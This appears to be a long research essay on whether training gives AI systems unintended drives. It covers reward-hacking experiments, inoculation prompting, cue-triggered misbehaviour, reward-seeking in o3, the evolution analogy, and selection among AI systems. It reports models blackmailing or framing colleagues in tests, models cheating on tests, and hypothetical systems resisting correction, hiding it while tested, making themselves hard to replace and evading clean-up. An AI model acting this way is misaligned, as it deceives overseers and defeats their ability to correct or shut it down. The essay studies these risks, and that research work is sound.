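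The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from adopting a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand its own trading programme. Jose and Stastny averaged the results with eight ratings from an automated audit to get a misalignment score. The score rose as the models learned to cheat, and the five training runs ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. It did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. When the training prompt included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that cheated scored about the same as those that had never learned to.

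Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept to this view when challenged. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. They suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct instead of replacing it. The model's stated attitude poorly predicted how further training would change it.

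There is also a less psychological explanation of why inoculation works. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model in which a prompt that already elicits the unwanted behaviour leaves training less to change. If training raises the behaviour to 100 per cent under the prompt, a simplified version is

later rate without the prompt = earlier rate without it + k × (1 − earlier rate with it)

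where k is the share of the change that carries over to situations without the prompt. Suppose a model cheats 10 per cent of the time normally and 80 per cent of the time with the prompt. Training with the prompt adds only 20 points, so even if k = 1 the model ends up cheating 30 per cent of the time without it. If it had trained without the prompt, it would have reached 100. On this account, it matters less whether the prompt makes cheating morally acceptable than how strongly it encourages cheating.

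Other studies have found weaker effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o and o3-mini on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, although GPT-4o became more deceptive on all three tests of deception and o3-mini on two. A pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" also became stronger in GPT-4o, but not as strong as in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It is fairly clear that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour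 elsewhere, but the size of the change depends heavily on the model, the training and the test.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Some of these tendencies appear only in situations that resemble training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

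Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions. With a system prompt to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. They suggest that models can learn conditional personas, triggered by seemingly insignificant details of a prompt.

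Inoculation can leave the same kind of problem. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt telling it to be malicious. The model behaved well without a system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back. More surprisingly, prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought it back to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues found that statements with the same form as an inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. If the model were applying a principle about when cheating is permissible, a statement forbidding it should not have this effect.

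*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an especially clear case of a habit tied to a cue. Two small models from the Qwen family cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when given the prompt used in training, and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the models had not deeply internalised the behaviour. Such a habit is too narrow to be a drive, but it could still be dangerous, because a model might pass every ordinary test and then misbehave when a user happened to supply the cue.

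### Telling one motive from another

Changing what a model believes is one way to separate motives that produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to OpenAI models. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

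Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model cares about its developers' wishes, and the first copy should do so if it cares about the grader.

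The researchers compared an early and a late version from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what the grader appeared to reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version followed the grader over users or leadership more than the early version did, but its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The model is therefore less likely to have simply become more responsive to authority of any kind.

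The method also detected the effect of training that rewarded cheating. On one matter of style, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version that had learned to reward hack shifted by 86. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention the exploits that either model had learned, so the increases suggest a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

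These results are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a system act to obtain reward, or at least a grader's approval. But they come from a single training run of o3 and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and Jose and Stastny's failed attempt to implant a belief makes this concern more serious. Comparing two copies with matched documents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

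The results also don't show that the models wanted approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek approval as a final goal or as an instrumental one, for example to avoid modification that would change some other goal. Either would lead it to satisfy the grader during training, but a model that sought approval only instrumentally would lose its reason to do so once graders could no longer affect anything it cared about.

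## Is training enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin, but they had no way to find out that their designers cared about coins. People, by contrast, have worked out that natural selection favoured fitness in their ancestors, and most of them still want other things. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that a highly capable AI system might also want other things, even if it understood exactly what its designers had trained it for. Critics mostly accept the facts about people, but argue that evolution is too unlike AI training for those facts to matter much.

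### People who understand fitness and want other things

Contraception is the usual example. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that sex is pleasurable whether or not it is likely to result in a child, and that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Similarly, a liking for sweetness evolved as a guide to energy, but people now buy artificially sweetened drinks because the drinks supply hardly any.

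Soares built an argument about AI on such examples in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Unlike their ape ancestors, humans can reason about fitness, but they haven't replaced their enjoyment of food with calculations about offspring, and they would resist anyone who tried to make them do so. Clever people often work hard to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to bring their desires into line with fitness.

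Soares attributes this to the structure of good reasoning. Many kinds of training reward accurate thinking, and its principles are much the same everywhere, as arithmetic is the same for apples and planets. But a mind can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal, so nothing comparable leads it to the goals its designers intended. He therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond the situations in its training but its good behaviour will not.

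Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and to answer moral questions correctly, and the AI does both reliably. He thinks these successes would be little evidence of what the AI would do once it became more capable. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to expect that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness.

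Many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that sperm and egg banks have to pay donors, which would be strange if people wanted as many descendants as possible. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children either. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that would replace all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevent every illness and leave the personality unchanged. They expect parents would eventually be delighted to get it for their children, which would mean parents care about children and not about DNA.

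The thought experiment is weaker than the point about sperm banks. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that selection concerns heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal could easily keep several spare copies of its genome in every cell, but this would not make it fitter. If the treated children could still pass on their traits, their parents would have lost little fitness. The objection doesn't apply to sperm banks, because a donor's children inherit his traits in the ordinary way.

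In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares says that people regularly trade fitness for other things, which he hopes nobody disputes. He separately argues that if AI systems cared about human good only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be very good, because things that go together in ordinary conditions tend to stop going together in extreme ones. The sweetest foods a forager could find were honey and ripe fruit, which are nourishing, but the sweetest substances a chemist can make are not foods at all. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly write on If Anyone Builds It that drives aimed slightly off target can be helpful for a while, until the creatures that have them become really smart.

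### What selection changes, and what training changes

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the most detailed objection to the comparison. Natural selection shapes adult minds only indirectly, by changing the genome, which influences how a brain starts out, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. The mind then develops through experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that people will use.

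Learning and selection also work at very different speeds. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second and that a human generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

He rounds this to about 1.2 billion updates in each brain, for every single update that selection makes to the genes.

Pope also argues that the behaviour of modern people doesn't show how minds formed in ancestral conditions would act in the modern world. The agents that ran past the coin had themselves gone through training, but modern people did not grow up as hunter-gatherers 50,000 years ago. A modern child starts learning afresh and comes to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs, in which the same program learned from different data, and it would be surprising if they had turned out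 the same.

On this account, a child who loves ice cream has come to want what its reward system rewards, so the mismatch is between the reward system and fitness rather than in the child's learning. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that selection could not act against a desire for ice cream because ancestral humans had none, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour in an AI system. That is a real advantage, but developers have to notice the behaviour first, and their own rewards can be wrong. Like the child, the models that learned to cheat on faulty tests were learning what their reward system rewarded.

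Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, likewise regards learning within a lifetime as the closer comparison. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train an agent to play a game such as Pac-Man. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to running that code, and an adult to the trained agent. Programmers therefore fill the role of evolution, and Byrnes expects this to continue because automated search is best at finding things that are very complicated but need little computation to run, such as a network that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

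Byrnes still expected very difficult problems with an AGI's motives, however people developed it. He had in mind an AGI that keeps learning as it works, and he doubted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was the right type of system. Today's language models are far more capable, but most still have fixed parameters while in use, and gradient descent produced most of their internal workings. In these respects they fit the comparison with evolution better than the AGI he had in mind.

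Some writers think the two processes are mathematically close. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. A standard version for one trait is

new average = old average + G × ∂(ln W)/∂z

where z is the average value of the trait, such as fur length, W is the population's average fitness, and G is the amount of heritable variation in the trait. Apart from the sign, this has the same form as the rule that adjusts a network's parameters, with G in place of the step size. But the formula applies only to things that animals inherit. It can describe a growing taste for sugar across a population, but not how one person came to love a particular café.

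| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is in a population | The connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| By what signal | Differences in reproduction | Pleasure, pain and other rewards, and errors in prediction | Errors in predicting text, then rewards from tests, graders or people |
| How often | Once a generation | Perhaps twice a second or more | After each batch of examples |
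| With what foresight | None | None in the learning rule, though learners can plan and parents can choose what a child encounters | None in gradient descent, though developers can choose the data, run tests and stop |

A comment on CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent* adds that culture is another process, which changes what each generation learns from, much like adjusting the training data.

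AI training is closer to lifetime learning than to evolution in what it changes and how often. It differs from lifetime learning mainly in where the reward comes from. A child is born with a reward system that natural selection has adjusted over hundreds of millions of years, while Byrnes expects programmers to start with whatever reward is easy and obvious and improve it by trial and error.

Lifetime learning also allows motives to differ from the reward. Many people who know that heroin is intensely pleasurable have no wish to try it. But lifetime learning doesn't suggest that motives are highly unpredictable. Blind people get none of the rewards that depend on sight, yet as far as anyone knows they care about other people as much as sighted people do.

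The strength of these objections depends on how much of adult motivation is innate. Tooby and Cosmides hold that people inherit many specialised adaptations for responding to things such as food, mates and kin. If they are right, selection shaped adult desires fairly directly, and the comparison with training is stronger. If the genome mostly supplies a general way of learning and a few simple rewards, Pope and Byrnes have the stronger argument.

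Yudkowsky and Soares themselves emphasise how different the two processes are in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, but they think the differences make matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion bases at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. They suspect that this limit is partly why people can be sincerely honest. Genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, and making people care about honesty was a simpler way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so that shortcut is less necessary.

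This explanation is speculative, and it creates a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If evolution and training differ so much that honesty would not carry over to AI systems, it isn't obvious why people's indifference to fitness would. They could answer that honesty is one specific outcome, while motives can differ from an objective in countless ways. That is a good reason to expect some mismatch, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch would be.

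### One species as evidence

Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, through which people pass on some of what they learn. When most other animals die, what they learned is lost. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived through culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

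Pope argues that AI would take a sharp left turn for the same reason humans did only if developers created a learner inside their training process whose own objective did not refer to human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, since it would be a terrible use of computing power even for someone who cared only about making the system more capable.

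Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputed this history. Animals already had many ways to pass things on besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond similarly when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do so, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If so, something other than the ability to pass on learning must have started human culture. Kulveit suggests that ideas began to spread and evolve from brain to brain. Since nobody understands the episode well, he thinks Pope cannot rule out an equivalent in AI. One reader answered that animals' ways of passing things on are far weaker than speech, which can convey both how to do something and why it works.

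Kulveit's criticism mostly concerns abilities. On motives, he remarked that evolution had kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except humans. That seems to overstate how well it has worked in other species. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by heading for the brightest part of the horizon, and near a town many crawl towards the street lamps and die. Their drive stopped serving fitness because their surroundings changed, without any increase in intelligence. People are unusual mainly because they can change their surroundings to suit their desires, and a highly capable AI system could do the same.

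The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little comfort in the idea that every person is a new training run. If that is true, what a mind ends up wanting depends heavily on its training data and conditions, and AI companies keep changing both. He also argued that it would have been reassuring about AI if people deliberately pursued fitness, so it must be at least somewhat worrying that they don't.

Pope replied with an argument about probability. An observation changes the odds of a hypothesis as follows:

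new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose we treat the human sharp left turn as evidence that intelligent systems in general tend to take them. Someone who starts at even odds on this hypothesis, and thinks humans would have had only a 1 per cent chance of taking one if it were false, should move to 100 to 1 in its favour. Pope thinks features peculiar to evolution made the human turn almost certain even if the hypothesis is false. If that chance was 90 per cent, the odds rise only to about 1.1 to 1. So Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence unless Pope is completely certain, but it may be very weak evidence.

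### Was fitness ever the objective?

The comparison also treats fitness as the equivalent of a training objective. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait in a given environment, not a target of the process. For example, selection favours bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, but favours bacteria that produce neither in others. By contrast, the reward for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, always depended on winning. So if people don't want fitness, that is weak evidence that an AI system would fail to learn a single objective that its training rewarded throughout.

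Sotala's critics answer that Go varies too, since what a winning position looks like depends on the opponent, much as what helps an animal reproduce depends on its surroundings. Selection can also favour a conditional trait, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat.

Another of their replies is that drives differ in how much they specify. The urge to breathe prescribes almost exactly one behaviour, while curiosity, altruism and fear of death prescribe hardly any, so people have to work out how to act on them, and their conclusions can change abruptly. For most of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, within a few generations, people learned how smallpox spread, organised international campaigns and eradicated it, all without acquiring a new drive. An AI system with similarly abstract motives might also begin to behave in ways that never came up in its training.

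Sotala responded that ancient people would have understood the wish to end a disease, even if the methods baffled them, just as modern readers can understand the motives of the characters in *Gilgamesh*. Both sides seem right. A system's conduct could change enormously while its motives stayed the same, which makes good behaviour in training a less reliable guide to later behaviour. But the smallpox campaign served much the same ends as older efforts to avoid disease, so unprecedented conduct need not conflict with earlier motives.

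Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite lesson from human history. He thinks only the fitness score matters, and that humans have done extraordinarily well by any reasonable measure of it. Using something like the number of copies of their genes, he puts their success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually turned creatures against fitness, he would expect to find ruins left by earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing, and nobody has found any. This is weak evidence, since there may never have been another species capable of leaving ruins.

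Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become relatively more common, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose 100 animals in a population of 1,000 carry a gene that helps its carriers but makes life harder for everyone. Carriers leave an average of 0.99 surviving offspring each, and the rest leave 0.9. If all the carriers' offspring inherit the gene, the next generation has 99 carriers and 810 others. The gene's share rises from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent, although there are fewer carriers and fewer animals overall.

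Cannell replied that his point holds under any sensible measure. He is right that creatures can serve a criterion well without wanting to, as the novelty-seeking birds of Sorg and colleagues did. But his evidence covers only results so far. One participant in the discussion put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and noted that many developed countries are already below 2.1. Selection may eventually favour people who want children for their own sake, but that would take many generations, and technology changes much faster.

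### Different motives, or drastically different ones?

Sotala distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from evolution. The weak one is that a trained system's motives may differ from its objective by some unknown amount. The strong one is that the motives will by default differ drastically from the objective, with catastrophic results.

The human case supports the weak conclusion because it is a real example of a process that favoured one thing and produced minds that want others. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. But a commenter there points out that the conclusion doesn't depend on evolution, because low training error never shows how a network achieved it.

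The strong conclusion goes well beyond what happened to people. Most people still want children and put great effort into raising them, although no designer checked whether they would. Soares would reply that people haven't yet had the chance to drift far because they lack technologies such as the DNA replacement he and Yudkowsky imagine. That may be so, but it is a prediction about people, so it can't be evidence for a prediction about AI.

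Experiments on trained networks now also provide more direct evidence than the comparison with evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties. That might be a reasonable starting point for guessing about a future war, but it would be an absurd way to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, when people could look at reports from the front. The experiments are like those reports, though they can't settle what would happen in systems much more capable than the ones researchers have tested.

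*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding, in which somebody chooses, rather than to natural selection. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and the dogs do it eagerly and well, but some also try to herd children and cars.

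## Are AI systems themselves subject to natural selection?

People choose among whole AI systems outside any training run, much as a shepherd chooses which dogs to breed. A company may build five versions of an assistant and release one. Customers keep it or cancel it, rivals imitate it if it sells, and engineers base the next version on whatever did well. If these choices amount to natural selection, AI systems could acquire drives in much the way animals did, whatever objectives their designers intended.

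### Lewontin's conditions

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) recounts the three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. None of them requires DNA or a living body. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competing AI systems will meet all three. They will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. People will copy the more accurate and cheaper ones more often. Even a network trained from scratch usually inherits the architecture and data of a successful predecessor. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement for it uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

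Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that the first can't, so it will tend to make more money and other firms will copy it. If one agent is easy to switch off and a company's daily operations depend on another, the second is more likely to be running a year later. Firms that refuse to use such agents may go out of business. Hendrycks also thinks several generations of AI systems could pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

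But he uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. His examples include technology that addicts its users, and an AI that leaves people jobless without knowing what a person is. A payroll program that people are afraid to replace would be selfish in this sense, although it does nothing to protect itself. So even if selection favours selfish systems, it doesn't follow that they will have a drive to survive.

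### How quickly a trait spreads

The Price equation, named after George Price, shows how selection changes the average value of any trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to this:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is a system's value for the trait, w is the number of copies people or machines make of it, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how much the trait and the number of copies vary together. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. The last term covers changes in the trait between a system and its successors, whose average value is z′, and gives more weight to systems with more copies.

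Suppose half of all AI systems resist correction (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). People make three copies of each compliant system and one of each resisting system, so w̄ is 2. If the copies are exact, the last term is zero, and

Cov(w, z)/w̄ = (0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/2 = −0.25

The resisting share falls from 50 per cent to 25. A second round of copying would reduce it to 10 per cent, and a third to under 4. If instead nobody supervises the copying, resisting systems might make three copies for every one that a compliant system makes, perhaps because people shut down most of the compliant ones. The average of w × z would then be 1.5 and the result +0.25, and the resisting share would rise to 75 per cent after one round and 90 per cent after two.

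The two cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions equally well. They have the same variation and heredity, and differ only in which systems get copied. Therefore, knowing that AI systems are subject to selection isn't enough to predict that they will become selfish.

The last term of the equation matters too. If one in ten successors of compliant systems becomes resistant, for instance because a faulty test rewarded it for cheating, the first round of careful copying leaves the resisting share at 32.5 per cent instead of 25. Over later rounds the share settles at 15 per cent, because retraining creates resisting systems as fast as people remove them.

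### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a clear case, offspring closely resemble their parents, variations are mostly small, and an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, since they multiply but don't mutate.

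By these standards, the development of AI is not very Darwinian. Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, while engineers copy good ideas from any system they can study, including a competitor's, so AI systems have no clearly separate lines of descent. Mutations in animals are typically small, but an AI company may replace a whole design at once. Digital copying can also be almost perfect, so it is unclear where variation would come from if designers did not introduce it. Designers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

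Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people do the selecting. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. Breeders have often selected dogs for obedience and low aggression, and they kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. Such breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions as fully as selection in the wild does, but the results are very different. Breeders' preferences explain why cocker spaniels have appealing faces, and describing the dogs' genes as manipulating the breeders adds nothing to that explanation.

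Boudry and Friederich therefore think Hendrycks's argument depends on using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems will undergo natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes selection by breeders. He then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the distinction by arguing that people in charge of AI are seldom free to choose what they would like, because a firm under pressure from its rivals will pick whichever system keeps it in business. That is a reasonable point about who is in control, but it doesn't show that the system that keeps a firm in business is selfish.

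They acknowledge limits to their reply. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because breeders can want dangerous things. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Like Hendrycks, they would also expect AI systems to seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off if the systems "went feral" and spent many generations copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

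### Can a system fool its breeder?

An AI system, unlike a dog being bred, might understand why people copy some systems and not others. Højmark and colleagues already found a version of OpenAI's o3 acting on its beliefs about what its grader rewarded. A more capable system that wanted to avoid correction might work out that people copy only compliant systems, and comply while they were testing it.

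A small change to the worked example shows the effect. Half the systems are compliant, 40 per cent resist openly, and 10 per cent resist secretly. People make three copies of every system that appears compliant and one copy of each of the rest.

| | Compliant | Resists openly | Resists but hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After one round | 68.2% | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| After two rounds | 77.6% | 6.9% | 15.5% |
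| After many rounds | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |

Selection still reduces the total share of resisting systems from a half to a sixth. The share falls no further, and people have failed to detect any of the resisting systems that remain. Someone who looked only at test results would conclude that the problem had gone away.

Boudry and Friederich give two answers to this objection. First, a system would have a reason to hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Second, for the process to be Darwinian, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

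The point about circularity is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection alone would create a motive to avoid correction. It is much less reassuring about AI in general, because the motive could have another source. A planner might derive it from an ordinary task, as Omohundro's chess robot does, or training might strengthen it by accident. People would then have to select against it, and the table shows how that could fail. Boudry and Friederich reasonably exclude such cases from a paper about natural selection because they are not Darwinian, but that does not make them less dangerous.

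Harris, a neuroscientist, describes conditions under which deception would spread instead of merely surviving. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's successors get. Suppose people judge by impressions, and a system's fitness is its real capability plus whatever it gains by deceiving them. An honest system with 7 points of capability then has a fitness of 7, but a system with 6 points of capability and 2 of deception has a fitness of 8 and gets more successors. A later system with 7 points of capability and 2 of deception would outdo both. Harris proves that the population ends up with as much capability and as much deception as its designs can reach.

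The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit, that capability and deception evolve independently, and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only ever reproduces itself. Without an assumption of this kind, fitness in the model need not rise, because a system may design worse successors. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and neither the systems nor the people in it can adapt to what the others do. It therefore excludes designers who learn to detect deception, as Boudry and Friederich expect them to.

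Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which systems to copy. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people. He acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. The coding models did this when they learned to end a program before any test could run.

### What do markets select for?

Even if every buyer and engineer chooses deliberately, the overall result may be one that none of them chose. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously but point out that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, costly legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although some critics had expected competition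 between providers to erode safety standards.

These outcomes depended on customers who cared about safety, on regulation and on liability laws. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to control in this way. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many more. Engineers also understand reactors far better than neural networks. One worry is that this ignorance makes selection blind. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though they note that some new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

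An air crash is also public and immediate, so passengers can easily avoid a careless airline. Many effects of an AI system are harder to see. Suppose two assistants start with the same number of subscribers, and one flatters its users while the other is frank. After a year, 90 per cent of users renew with the flattering assistant and 60 per cent with the frank one. The flattering assistant's share of the remaining subscribers rises from 50 to 60 per cent. This happens even if no user asked for flattery and no engineer intended it, because the covariance in the Price equation does not depend on whether anyone has noticed the trait.

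Charles Darwin described a middle ground between methodical breeding and natural selection, which he called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like best. Markets for AI seem to fit this description better than they fit the other two. The comparison supports Hendrycks's claim that markets can favour traits nobody wants. But those traits are more likely to be ones that please buyers or escape their notice than a drive for dominance, since most buyers would object to an assistant that refused to be switched off.

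An agent could still gain from being hard to replace. A programming agent might, for example, tend to write tangled code that only it can maintain. Its customers would renew because leaving would be expensive, and the supplier would build the next version from this profitable one. If this happened over several versions, the agents might get better at making themselves indispensable. Selection would then have produced a standing tendency that kept the system in use, without anyone specifying it, which is close to what Hendrycks predicts. The agent would not need any idea of its own survival, just as an animal can have a taste for sugar without any idea of fitness.

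### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. In their abstract, partly reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they cite methods already in development, such as evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves. They think such systems could cause a new major transition in evolution, a change in what evolves. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

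Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection emerges in an open environment without human control. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is essentially the distinction he and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral systems. In his view, most of the cutting-edge methods that Müller et al. describe are domesticated, since people still define the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

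They are less confident than Boudry that people can keep control. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* summarises their argument that imperfect control would favour systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and 10 of them have a feature that makes them hard to find. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones, leaving about 10 ordinary copies and 5 elusive ones. The elusive share rises from 1 per cent to about a third, and then to about 96 per cent if the survivors multiply and people repeat the clean-up. No copy needs foresight for this to happen, but some copies must already be running outside human control and must pass on the feature.

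Boudry wrote to the journal that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle may justify acting early, for example by restricting which systems can copy themselves, but it isn't evidence about how soon the danger will arrive.

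Better evidence would require a way to measure how close a system is to evolving by itself. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to examine the whole arrangement in which a model operates, not just the model. That seems right, because a model that can't copy itself may run inside software that can.

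Two other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, suggest a less hostile outcome in which humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. If an AI system could reproduce only as part of such a partnership, selection would be much less likely to favour traits that harmed its human partners. The institute acknowledges that the idea is speculative.

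### Would self-perpetuation replace every other goal?

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas has argued that competition among AI systems would eventually leave self-perpetuation as the only lasting goal, whatever goals their programmers gave them, because a system that spends some of its resources on anything else will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. In 2020, James Miller and colleagues argued that AGIs able to rewrite their own goals might do so in a highly competitive environment to bargain and make threats more effectively, and so end up with nearly the same goals.

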